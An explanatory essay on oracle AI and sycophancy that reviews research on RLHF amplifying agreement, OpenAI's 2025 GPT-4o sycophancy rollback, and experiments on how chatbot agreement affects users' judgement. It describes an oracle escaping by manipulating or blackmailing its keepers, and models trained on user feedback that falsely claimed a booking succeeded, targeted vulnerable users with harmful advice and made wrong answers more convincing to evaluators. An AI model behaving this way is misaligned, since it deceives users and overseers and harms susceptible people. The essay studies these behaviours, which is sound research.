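# How AI assistants influence their users through sycophancy and persuasion, and what this shows about oracle AI

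## The claim that an AI which only answers still acts through its readers

An oracle AI, or oracle, is a proposed artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. Writers on AI safety usually imagine it as superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person at nearly every intellectual task. They also usually imagine it with no machinery to operate and no internet connection. People type in a question, read the reply and decide for themselves what to do about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long history of debate on the idea.

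In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished oracles from "genies", which carry out a command and then wait for the next one, and "sovereigns", which pursue broad aims without waiting for commands. Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 15*, her summary of the chapter, that a calculator is already a very narrow oracle. A general oracle could be a tool with no aims, or a rational agent that can act only by answering.

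Oracle AI is attractive because a person stands between every answer and its consequences. The idea still has defenders. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) cites the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, a system without goals of its own that would pair a model of the world with a machine for answering questions about it.

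### The warning of 2012

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Much of the danger it describes comes from the oracle's influence on its reader. Engineers can cut a computer's network connections, but an oracle is useless unless someone reads its answers, and that person is the weak point. The oracle's fastest route to power would be social engineering, the security term for getting past a barrier by manipulating people instead of machines.

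*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists ways an oracle might act through its readers. The oracle could feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail its keepers, or give answers that subtly change the world until someone releases it.

Limiting an oracle to very short answers does not fully remove the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke thought it highly unlikely that a single "yes" or "no" would free an oracle, but they pointed out that a system that optimizes for more than its next reward might give a series of replies that are each safe alone but dangerous in combination. Suppose an oracle may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", with the last reserved for questions that the evidence cannot settle. A ministry choosing between two dams might get "yes" to every question about the dangers of one and "undetermined" to every question about the dangers of the other. It would probably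 build the second dam, even though no single reply had looked wrong.

Armstrong and O'Rourke conceded that nobody knew how easily answers could manipulate people. They pointed to informal role-playing games in which a person playing the oracle tried to talk a supervisor into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. They also described news aggregators as very weak manipulative oracles, because aggregators feed readers stories that confirm what the readers already think. Neither is strong evidence, so they assumed the worst in their mathematical model, which stipulates that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs leads to its escape and that escape earns it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward then picks such an output. The model is useful for designing safeguards, but it cannot show that people can be manipulated this way, because it assumes that they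 can.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also worked through a case in which an oracle can cause trouble without planning to escape. The oracle forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, a company earns a fixed amount *x*. If investors and customers do read it, the company earns 0.7*x* + 0.6*p*, where *p* is the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 once people have read a forecast of 6. Suppose, going beyond their experiment, that the designers reward the oracle for being right after publication. A forecast then comes true only if *p* = 0.7*x* + 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 1.75*x*, or 10.5 for this company. Training would push the oracle towards 10.5, a figure that is correct only because people believed it. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by rewarding their oracle only on the rare occasions when its answer stays hidden from everyone.

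Mattsson and colleagues call the same difficulty performativity and describe it as a basic problem for any oracle that makes predictions. They also repeat the 2012 argument that isolating a system offers little safety if its aims conflict with those of its users.

People have long disputed whether an oracle must have goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that it must, in an essay summarised by LessWrong. He reasoned that to hold correct beliefs, a system has to select a few correct ones from a great many incorrect ones. That selection is already a goal, and more computing power and resources would serve it, so the oracle would have a reason to acquire them. The last step is doubtful. A calculator picks out correct answers without considering what would help it calculate better, and it is unclear at what point, if any, a more general system would start to consider this.

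### The precautions, and how people use assistants

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom drew practical advice from their analysis. How well it would hold against a superintelligent system is a separate matter, but the reasoning behind each item is simple enough:

- Ask narrow questions. The strictest version, which *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) includes in its overview of the field, allows only "yes" or "no".
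- Keep the answers short, since a short message has less room for persuasion.
- Hold no long, undirected conversations. Each further exchange reveals more about the reader and offers another chance to work on them.
- Reset the system between answers. Otherwise it could spread a manipulation over many replies, each of them harmless when read alone.
- Prefer answers that people can check. Nobody has to trust the source of a proof if a mathematician can go through it line by line.

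People now use AI systems in nearly the opposite way. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are chatbots built on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) puts the monthly users of conversational AI at more than a billion. These users ask a broad range of questions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations.

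Some users ask AI assistants what to do in their own lives. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, examined a random sample of a million conversations. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and roughly 6% of these included such a request. About a quarter of those requests concerned work and careers.

Users can hardly check the answers to such questions, because whether to leave a partner or change careers depends on their own values and on facts nobody has yet. Cheng and colleagues point out that there is no agreed correct answer to judge the reply against. They use the word "oracle" in its older sense, for an authority like the one at Delphi. The Delphic oracle was hard to reach and spoke ambiguously, so its visitors had to do much of the thinking themselves. An AI assistant is always available, answers specifically and confidently,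 and will discuss an unresolvable question for as long as the user likes. ChatGPT can also remember earlier conversations, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that in some cases this memory made its sycophancy worse.

### Four premises

The 2012 warning combines several claims, and a finding can support one without bearing on the others. The division below is a reconstruction; Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not set out their argument in these steps.

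- The influence premise: answers change what readers believe and do.
- The selection premise: something in how the system is made favours answers for their effect on readers.
- The steering premise: the system can direct that effect toward an outcome of its own.
- The growth premise: the effect grows with capability faster than readers' defences do.

The influence premise is true to some degree of every encyclopedia and weather forecast, and by itself it is no cause for alarm. If the selection premise also holds, the AI resembles the oracle that learns to forecast 10.5. Its answers succeed because of their effect on readers, though it has no stake in any company. The fear that an oracle might gain power through its answers also requires the steering premise, and the fear that nobody could stop it requires the growth premise as well.

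Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she should quit her job. To find evidence that the assistant's answer influences people, researchers would have to compare people who received it with similar people who did not, for example by counting how many in each group had resigned three months later. They can't make this comparison by reading conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts in its own study don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead.

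Researchers can test the selection premise by examining how an assistant is trained. One of Anthropic's examples of a bad reply is an assistant telling a user that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". The company classes this as sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. If users rate this reply above one that asks about their savings, and the developer trains the next version on those ratings, the pleasing reply should become more common. Researchers can check the first step by comparing the two replies' scores, and the second by comparing the assistant's behaviour before and after training.

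Sycophancy does not support the steering premise. A sycophantic assistant encourages both the user who wants to leave a job and the user who wants to stay, so its influence follows what each user already wants and does not push them towards a common outcome. Evidence of steering would be answers that moved both users towards the same choice, such as resigning, using whatever argument suited each, because that choice served an aim of the system. If a company instructed the assistant to talk people into resigning and it succeeded, this would show that a system can direct its influence, but towards an outcome the company had chosen.

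To test the growth premise, researchers would have to put the same question to several generations of assistant, with comparable users each time. Because the premise compares how fast the assistants' influence grows with how fast users' resistance grows, researchers would also need to measure how well users resist after a warning, a night to think or a second opinion.

### What assistants can and cannot test

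To make an assistant, OpenAI starts with a base model trained on a large body of text, trains it further on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and an update makes the kinds of response that scored well more likely. The reward depends on correctness and safety, and also on whether users like the answer. The score often comes from a preference model, which is trained on human comparisons of answers to predict which one people would prefer.

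The other is the randomised persuasion experiment. Researchers ask participants for their opinion on an issue, then randomly assign them either to discuss it with a chatbot or to join a control group, which talks about something unrelated or has no conversation. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in every other respect, so the conversation caused any difference in their later opinions beyond what chance would produce. The average difference is the persuasion effect. Researchers can measure behaviour in the same way, such as whether people sign a petition or give money.

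Even with such tools, studying assistants only partly tests the 2012 claim. Assistants surpass most people at some tasks, but the oracle in the warning surpasses everyone at nearly all tasks, including predicting how a given reader will react. If assistants already change minds, a more capable system could presumably do so too. But finding no sign that assistants steer their users would be only weak reassurance about a system with far greater abilities and perhaps different training.

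Developers want AI assistants to be helpful and well liked, not to serve as oracles, and many assistants can also search the web or run programs. A cautious oracle designer might reward only verified accuracy. Evidence from assistants about the selection premise therefore applies to an oracle only to the extent that its developers train it in a similar way.

The readers also differ. In the warning, they are a few keepers who know that the machine may be dangerous. Assistants have a vast public that seeks them out, usually with a question in mind and often with a preferred answer. Someone who asks an assistant about quitting their job may have already decided to resign, so their resignation wouldn't show that the assistant had influenced them. Random assignment deals with this problem, but participants in experiments usually discuss a subject that the researchers picked, and they may care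 about it much less than someone thinking of quitting cares about their job.

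## How training on user approval produces agreement

Developers usually train assistants on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so RLHF is the natural place to test the selection premise. If the people judging responses even slightly prefer agreement, RLHF can amplify that preference.

The preference model learns from comparisons in which a person, often a paid crowd-worker, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and the usual formula for turning two scores into a prediction is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

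P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Two answers with the same score should each be chosen half the time. An answer that scores one point higher should be chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should be chosen 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include people's reasons for choosing an answer, so any quality that leads them to choose it more often raises its score, whether that quality is correctness or agreement with the user.

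The last step is to optimise the assistant for a high score. In the simplest method, best-of-N sampling, the assistant writes N drafts and the user receives the one that scores highest.

### From a small preference to a large effect

Suppose a user states a false belief and that, before training on user approval, the assistant would agree in 30% of its drafts and correct the user in the rest. When raters compare an agreeing draft with a correcting draft of equal quality, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

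If the drafts differ in no other way, best-of-N picks an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N drafts agrees. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 30% for one draft, 76% for four and 99.7% for sixteen. This happens even though the raters only slightly preferred agreement, because best-of-N always picks the draft with the highest score.

Real drafts also differ in clarity, accuracy and detail, which weakens the effect. Suppose these differences give both kinds of draft a bell curve of scores with a standard deviation of 1, five times the bonus for agreement. The best of sixteen drafts then agrees with the user only about 38% of the time. How much selecting the best draft amplifies raters' preference for agreement depends on the size of that preference relative to everything else they reward.

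Reinforcement learning changes the assistant itself instead of picking among its drafts, and developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known solution to this problem. Ideal training would multiply the original probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer optimises, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. In the simple version of the example, where drafts differ only in agreement, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.22. The assistant would agree 34% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 10 and 96% at β = 20.

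Shapira and colleagues prove a general condition under which training on user approval makes an assistant more sycophantic. Under light optimisation, agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections do. Under heavy optimisation the highest scores matter more, so a few very well-written agreeing answers can increase agreement even if most agreeing answers score badly. If the original model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has little agreement to amplify. In their computational experiments, they found that reward gaps of this kind were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered.

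### The first evidence from working assistants

Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI risk, warned in 2021 that training on human judgement could teach models to please the people judging them. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that models tended to echo opinions that users stated when introducing themselves. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, then looked for the same behaviour in assistants already on the market and investigated whether human preferences caused it.

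"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Assistants that could name the author of a famous poem often went along with a user who credited it to someone else.

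Sharma and colleagues examined what raters had rewarded in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of that choice, although truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the example above is realistic.

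The preference model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated replies to a user who believed them. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time.

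Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects, however. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose among up to 32 drafts, the assistant became less likely to change its answers to match the user's beliefs or to repeat the user's mistakes. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback more often. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so human ratings at that stage cannot be its only source. Still, a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, and this one did not.

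### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Eighteen months later, an OpenAI update accidentally made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice OpenAI published after the withdrawal, called the updated model "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's longer account of 2 May added that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

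The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its earlier notice, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that isolates the thumbs signal from the other changes, so the episode fits the mechanism well but doesn't show how much each change contributed to the shift.

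Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy, and it chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers'.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so it measured much the same approval that the new reward signal had encouraged. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

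OpenAI monitored the finished rollout for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version in full, which took about a day.

### Training on user feedback alone

In OpenAI's update, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one signal among several. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already examined what happens when user feedback is the only reward. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. Over several rounds, the model talked to these simulated users, who rated it positively or negatively,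 and was trained on their ratings.

The researchers built four settings. In one, users asked about political questions, and the model learned to endorse even extreme views. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs, theft or violence, and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The model's advice was almost entirely appropriate at first, but within a few rounds of training it was giving that encouragement.

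In the other two settings, the model learned behaviour other than flattery. In one, users asked it to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the last setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience, which raised their later ratings of the chatbot. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead.

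Williams and colleagues did not expect most real people to reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% of users did so. The model received a description of each user, which presented these 2% as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to advise everyone else properly. The result held when the descriptions no longer called anyone gullible, because the model could use other differences between users.

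Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. In the 2% experiment, the trained model scored no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, since those tests seldom resemble a conversation with a susceptible user. The researchers also tried two remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely decreased, but the model's scores on the public tests improved.
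- They had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped claiming false success and instead steered users away from booking, which the filter was less able to recognise.

Williams and colleagues also let the model write out its reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The experiments involved no real people, and other language models supplied the ratings. The results therefore show what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how many real users would give it.

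### Wrong answers that people believe

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human evaluators. They had no opinion for a model to flatter and earned more for judging correctly, so any gain in approval had to come from more convincing answers.

The researchers gave one small model questions about long passages of text and had another write computer programs. They trained the question-answering model twice, once with a preference model built from general chat ratings and once with one built for the task. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because their pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program.

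After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output, but the output was barely more correct. To see whether errors had become harder to spot, Wen and colleagues looked at questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the task-specific preference model and from 47% to 70% with the general one. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

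The evaluators' written comments help explain how this happened. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it defended wrong answers with consistent arguments and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few tests that evaluators tended to write. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these later programs and ran slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort.

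A comparison experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When the researchers rewarded the models for correct answers instead of a stand-in for human approval, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators were short of time, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for today's assistants. But the time limits resemble ordinary practice, in which people rate answers quickly and developers treat their ratings as evidence of quality.

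### Warmth without a reward

Assistants can also become more agreeable without being optimised for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations to sound friendlier while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the friendlier replies, without raters scoring anything during the training.

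The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by an average of 7.4 percentage points across tests of general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Most of the increase in errors was therefore a general loss of accuracy, which sycophancy made worse.

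Training on the same conversations in a cold, concise style produced no consistent decline, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the retraining itself, was responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted the result because people often soften unwelcome truths when they communicate warmly, and a model that imitates their warmth may learn to do the same. Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would miss the change.

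This result complicates the case for the selection premise, because imitation can also produce agreement. An agreeable assistant is not by itself evidence that training selected answers for their effect on people. Williams, Wen and their colleagues provided stronger evidence by changing the reward and observing a change in behaviour.

### What developers have done about it

A developer can try to correct the preference model. Sharma and colleagues made a less sycophantic version of Claude 2's preference model by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of every conversation it scored. The drafts this version chose were consistently less sycophantic than those the ordinary one chose. Shapira and colleagues derive a more exact correction, which penalises agreement just enough to keep training from making the assistant more sycophantic than it was before. To apply it, a developer needs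 a reliable way to recognise agreement with a false belief, because also penalising agreement with true beliefs would do harm.

In 2025, OpenAI said it would use training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, add sycophancy tests to its release checks, and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in the feedback it used. That might favour honest advice that users come to appreciate later, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval.

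Anthropic uses an automated audit to score its models for sycophancy, which the audit defines as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or apology. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's system card (the technical document released with a model) showing that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77, over roughly 4,000 investigations each.

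These scores are low, but they come from the developer's own procedure, and an average can hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced. A model that scored a perfect 1 with 98% of users and the worst possible 10 with the other 2% would average 1.18, which is better than the score of either version of Opus.

An independent study, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), compared eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In the main test, a model read one of 240 short stories and judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly. The researchers then added one line of pushback from the user and asked again. They also repeated each exchange without that line, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. The measured effect is how much more often models changed their answers with the pushback than without it.

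Opus 5 did not move, even on stories where its own first answers had varied. Other models moved a great deal, but which ones moved most depended on the wording of the pushback. Four of them illustrate this, with effects in percentage points as reported by Huang and Zhang:

| Model | User states the opposite view, fairly confidently | User mildly questions the answer, stating no view |
|---|---|---|
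| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 would rank far ahead of Sonnet 5 on a test that used only the first kind of pushback, but behind it on a test that used only the second. Across the models in the main analysis, rankings based on stated opinions were almost uncorrelated with rankings based on mere disputes.

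The averages also understate how much a user's opinion sways the models on difficult questions. Most of the stories were easy, meaning that a model gave the same verdict every time. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5's verdicts were most split, a fairly confident opinion from the user raised its rate of changing sides by 91.7 points. Personal advice often concerns such close calls, so an assistant giving it may be much easier to sway than its overall score suggests.

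A model is sometimes right to change its answer. Huang and Zhang ran a second test with arithmetic problems, which have known answers. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any new work. A simple count of changed answers would not distinguish the two models. The tests also consist of one question and one line of pushback, so they do not measure excessive praise or what happens over a long conversation.

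### What training selects for

The evidence supports the selection premise for assistants. RLHF makes answers more common when people react well to them, and people may react well because an answer pleased or convinced them as well as because it informed them correctly. None of the developers or researchers gave a model the goal of influencing anyone. In Wen's experiment, the reward was meant to measure correctness, but training on it still made wrong answers more persuasive.

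Training on users' own ratings can teach a model to tailor its influence to individual users. Each rating comes with the user's conversation, and sometimes with a memory of earlier ones, so the model can learn which responses win approval from which users. This is why Williams's model could learn to treat 2% of its users differently. Training on comparisons by paid annotators mostly avoids this risk, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and can only learn what works on annotators in general.

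It also matters how long after an answer the user's reactions count toward the reward. Ordinary RLHF rewards an answer for the impression it makes when someone rates it and ignores what that person does later. In Williams's smoking experiment, what users did next affected the ratings, and the model learned to influence what they did. This is closer to the steering premise than flattery is, although the influence still served only to raise the ratings. In theory, rewards covering longer periods should strengthen this tendency. But when Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour.

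Wen's comparison experiment indicates that an oracle rewarded only for answers verified as correct would avoid much of this pressure to agree. But personal questions rarely have a verified answer, so developers who train on them have to rely on someone's opinion of the reply.

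## What agreement does to the judgement of the person who receives it

Training on users' approval makes agreeable answers more common, but people might enjoy the agreement and then ignore it, which would count against the influence premise. Several randomised experiments have tested this since 2025, with mixed results.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first measured how common agreement was in 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and then tested its effect on people.

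The first test used 3,027 open-ended requests for advice that people had also answered. Another language model marked whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Cheng and colleagues then calculated the share of endorsements among the replies that took a side, which was 39% for the human answers.

The headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate of 39%, which suggests that the 49% is in percentage points and that the models endorsed the user in nearly nine of every ten replies that took a side. A relative increase of 49% would put the models at only about 58%. Most replies took no side, so for a typical model only 885 of the 3,027 replies entered the calculation.

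The second test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked only posts where the vote had gone against the writer, so the human rate of endorsement was 0% by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of these cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top human reply said that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

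In the third test, the models read 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They endorsed 47%, again counting only replies that took a side.

A forum vote is a questionable standard of right and wrong, because the voters hear only one side of the story and may share the norms of a particular community. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with paid crowd-workers as judges. But *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026), a July letter in *Science*, raises a broader doubt. In a passage quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng points out that people flatter each other too, so highly rated comments from strangers may not reflect how people respond in ordinary social life.

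In their published reply, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They had compared the assistant with a neutral outsider, and they left open whether friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do. A neutral outsider seems a fair baseline when users ask whether they were in the wrong, since someone who wanted a friend's loyalty would have less reason to ask a machine. But the 49% is then a difference from strangers' verdicts, and some of that difference may be ordinary kindness.

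### Three experiments on conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum. In each, voters had found the writer at fault, but GPT-4o's reply had sided with the writer. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the voters. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

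In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the other was critical. The table compares the ratings of people who received agreement with those of people who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
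|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, probably because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a story they have just read. Even so, an eight-round conversation with a chatbot changed how people judged their own conflicts.

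Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source made a significant difference to these judgements. Participants trusted a reply less when the researchers presented it as coming from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling replies as AI-generated would therefore be a weak defence against this influence.

The closest these experiments came to measuring behaviour was the message participants wrote to the other person. About 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. But the message was to an imaginary friend, so apologising had no real consequences. The third experiment involved a real conflict, but it recorded only what participants said they were willing to do, not whether they apologised.

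Agreement can also be the right answer. In the imagined disputes, participants took the role of someone whom voters had at least found to be at fault. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some of the 800 participants had presumably behaved well. For them, a higher rating may have been more accurate and an apology may have been unnecessary. The third experiment shows that agreement changes how people judge themselves, but not how often it makes that judgement less accurate.

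### What the agreement is compared with

A more serious limit is that every participant received either agreement or criticism. If people who received agreement rate themselves a point higher than people who received criticism, agreement may have raised the first group's ratings, criticism may have lowered the second group's, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, add that without a group that received no advice, the experiments cannot show how consulting an AI differs from not consulting one.

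Rathje, Ye and colleagues did include such a group in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Their three experiments on American politics involved 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, participants discussed gun control with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to validate the participant's view and another to question it, and gave the third no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

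The validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbot made them less so. The validating chatbot's users also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. But Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models, without special instructions, had no effect on political attitudes. The study therefore shows that strong agreement can have these effects, but it gives little reason to think that an ordinary assistant changes political opinions in this way in one short conversation.

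Another comparison with neutral answers, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic or an impartial chatbot. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than those who used the impartial one. This suggests that part of the large gap in Cheng's experiments came from the criticism, although the study is not a direct replication, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right.

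### Why agreement makes people more confident

Agreement should raise a person's confidence only to the extent that it is more likely when they are right than when they are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds of being right after the reply = odds before × P(agreement if right) / P(agreement if wrong)

Someone who is unsure whether they behaved badly might put the chance that they were right at 50%. In the forum test, the models sided with 51% of people whom the voters had found at fault. If the voters were correct, and the models would side with everyone who was in the right, agreement would be about twice as likely for someone in the right as for someone in the wrong. It should then raise this person's confidence to about 66%, which is the most that agreement could justify. If the person instead mistakes the assistant for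 an independent judge who would side with a wrongdoer only one time in ten, their confidence will rise to 91%, which is 25 points too high.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, proved a related result for an assistant that never states a falsehood. They consider a perfectly rational user who tells a chatbot a hypothesis, *h*\*, and receives an example in return. An unbiased chatbot would draw its example from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws it from the cases that *h*\* predicts. If *d*₀ is what the user knew at the start and *d*₁ is the new example, then, averaged over the hypotheses such users might state and the examples they might receive,

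E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

On average, then, the example brings users no closer to the truth. But an individual user who keeps seeing examples that fit the same guess will become more and more sure of it. The user's only error is to assume that the chatbot did not choose its examples to fit the guess, so this can happen without vanity or wishful thinking.

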